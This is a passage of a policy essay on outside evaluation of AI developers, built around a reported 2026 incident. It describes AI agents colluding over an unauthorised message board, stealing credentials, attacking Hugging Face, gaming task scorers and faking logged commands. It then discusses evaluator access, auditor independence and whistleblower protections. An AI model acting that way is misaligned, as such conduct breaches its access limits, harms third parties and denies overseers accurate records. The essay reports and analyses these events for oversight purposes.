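On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and METR each published a report on the attack, so readers can compare a developer's account with an outsider's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

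OpenAI could use all its own systems and staff, and it had help from the security firm CrowdStrike. The outside evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had set up, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the internal research model that led the attack, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running the models and searching their training data for similar behaviour.

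The two reports agree on the main events. Agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages through Artifactory, a service that supplies software packages. They found Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet, uploaded malicious datasets on 11 July and then ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

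This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because OpenAI supplied the outsiders' data and used their findings in its own report. The outsiders did not see that report before publication or check its claims. Hugging Face is a better check because it has its own records. It also says it cut the agents off on 13 July.

Only OpenAI investigated what happened before and after the attack. The agreed period for the outsiders' work ran from 26 June to 13 July, somewhat longer than Fortune had reported, but nearly all their data dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI traces the agents' messages back to May. It also describes a second break-in on 19 July, this time into its own systems. Agents running on another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to take administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud computing.

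The outside evaluators' scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the most damaging information about the company's carefulness came from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) relied on OpenAI's own report to describe the signs that staff had missed or failed to act on. An independent evaluator with a narrow scope can reveal less about a developer than a fairly candid developer reveals about itself.

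The outside evaluators added the most information about the agents' goals. OpenAI's introduction describes the attack as a by-product of models trying to solve their test tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

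These accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also discusses reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. But while a regulator might respond to an overly persistent model by restricting its tools, hundreds of agents cooperating to fake success are also a reason to distrust the model's test scores.

There is also reason to distrust the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, an agent had faked commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious experiments, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. An honest company could therefore hand over complete files that its own models had altered.

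### What six days allowed

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search, including some they had already seen. OpenAI was cooperative, but the findings depended heavily on its choices, because the report would have been much thinner if the company had stopped at two days.

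To check the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. If somebody had removed the transcripts behind 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those messages more than 99% of the time. The method can't detect messages missing from the board's own records, which also came from OpenAI.

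Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. The investigators saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

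OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside evaluators' report. It allowed them to quote 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning, although the private version contained over 100, and it removed some details of how the main model was trained. The evaluators state that, apart from what the report mentions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement. Such statements help readers who can't see the missing information learn whether it mattered to the conclusions.

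METR took no fee for the analysis, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to return can feel pressure to be gentle even if it is never paid.

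### OpenAI's pilot with four evaluators

On 16 November 2026, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced the first phase of a programme of embedded assessments. It had signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
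- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and separately assess whether OpenAI's systems can recognise such behaviour. It can decide how to conduct the first assessment, but Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of the second was still under discussion.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests of alignment that OpenAI runs after training.
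- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish what it finds.

The topics are well chosen, and the access goes well beyond ordinary pre-release testing. Apollo can examine training data and code and send prompts to unfinished versions of models. But OpenAI limits this access to agreed models, periods and questions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it would be technically infeasible. It has agreed not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. That promise is hard to enforce, since Apollo can't easily judge whether a file it hasn't seen contains a trade secret.

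OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence that Apollo publishes. Readers may therefore be unable to check a conclusion, as is the case with many of the developer's own claims.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff members who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too much. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

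Transluce can examine at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI but can't publish any results about it. This is the worst restriction, because outsiders know least about such models. The full findings will still go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and a regulator could ask for them or perhaps get a court to order their release. Charnock and colleagues mention that a US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

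Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of organisations but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though its publisher is suing OpenAI. The article points out that OpenAI called METR's assessment "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October.

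Limits on outside evaluators' access may already be affecting what they can conclude. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale, which had found the agents' posts on the German wiki, thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. If so, a regulator should not treat the lack of a finding as good news.

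### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

OpenAI picked four respected organisations, but another developer could pick lenient ones. This can happen without bribery, because an evaluator that reports serious problems may not be invited back. Over time, the evaluators with the most experience inside companies may be those that companies find easiest to work with.

Legislation does not always solve this. Charnock and colleagues quote the Illinois law as requiring a large developer to "annually retain a third party", which leaves the developer to choose and pay that third party. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and accept standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry. Some US bank examiners already have to wait a year before taking paid work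 from a bank they examined.

Two California bills in 2025 proposed oversight of outside AI evaluators. AB 1405, as drafted that year, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. This would help a regulator notice auditors with bad records, but it would not stop auditors from depending on their clients' fees. SB 813, as introduced, went further. The attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI developers and could withdraw approval from any body that lost its independence from the industry.

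The original SB 813 also gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The proposal from Governor Newsom's experts in November 2026 deals with this problem more directly. The state might assign auditors to companies, so that developers couldn't reward lenient auditors with more work.

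Outside evaluators don't necessarily think independently of developers. They often use the same methods, and the investigators at OpenAI even used the company's model. Transluce will start from the tests that OpenAI already runs, so it will have to look deliberately for hazards that none of them cover. A regulator could reduce this problem by using several evaluators with different backgrounds, such as computer security and accident investigation.

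### What employees can reveal

Employees can know about problems that evaluators have no permission to investigate. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the outsiders had agreed to investigate. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may informally tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. They list this as one reason developers might worry about embedded assessments, but for a regulator it is a benefit. OpenAI's control over whom Apollo may interview therefore seriously limits what Apollo can learn.

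Employees have also gone to the press. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then looked again and confirmed it. That year the newspaper also reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. OpenAI's executives had told the staff and the board, but not the public or the police.

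The first case is stronger evidence because the company eventually agreed with the employee. Often a regulator has only one person's word, and that person may have a grudge or may not know that another team fixed the problem. Documents help a great deal, as does a second employee who describes the same events without having spoken to the first.

### Why employees stay silent

The absence of a whistleblower is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If 20 people know about a hazard and each independently has a 2% chance of speaking up, there is a 67% chance that nobody does. A regulator who initially put the probability of a hazard at 30% would lower it only to 22% after hearing nothing, even if nobody ever raises a false alarm. If legal protection raised each person's chance of speaking up to 5%, the chance of nobody speaking up would fall to 36%.

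California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist, and it may not cover contractors or engineers outside the safety teams. General California employment law protects other employees who report a violation, but not those who report a danger when no law has been broken.

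In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. Their main complaint was that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Protection has since improved in the European Union, where it has included reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

Unenforceable confidentiality agreements can still deter employees from speaking out, because those who can't afford a lawyer may not know that the terms are invalid. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from these terms. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had required staff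 to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

Equity also discourages disclosure even when nobody threatens to take the shares away. If an employee holds $2 million in shares and expects a disclosure to lower the share price by 5%, they expect speaking up to cost them $100,000. Colleagues would lose money too, and might resent the disclosure.

Even a brave employee may not know whether there is anything to report. An engineer who saw the alert on 27 June would have known that agents were somewhere they should not be, but could hardly have known whether this amounted to a catastrophic risk under SB 53. It is just as hard to tell whether a company has violated its safety framework if the wording is vague, as OpenAI said its own was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause, so it can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong.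 But an employee who has to guess what a court will consider reasonable, with a career at stake, will often wait for clearer evidence.
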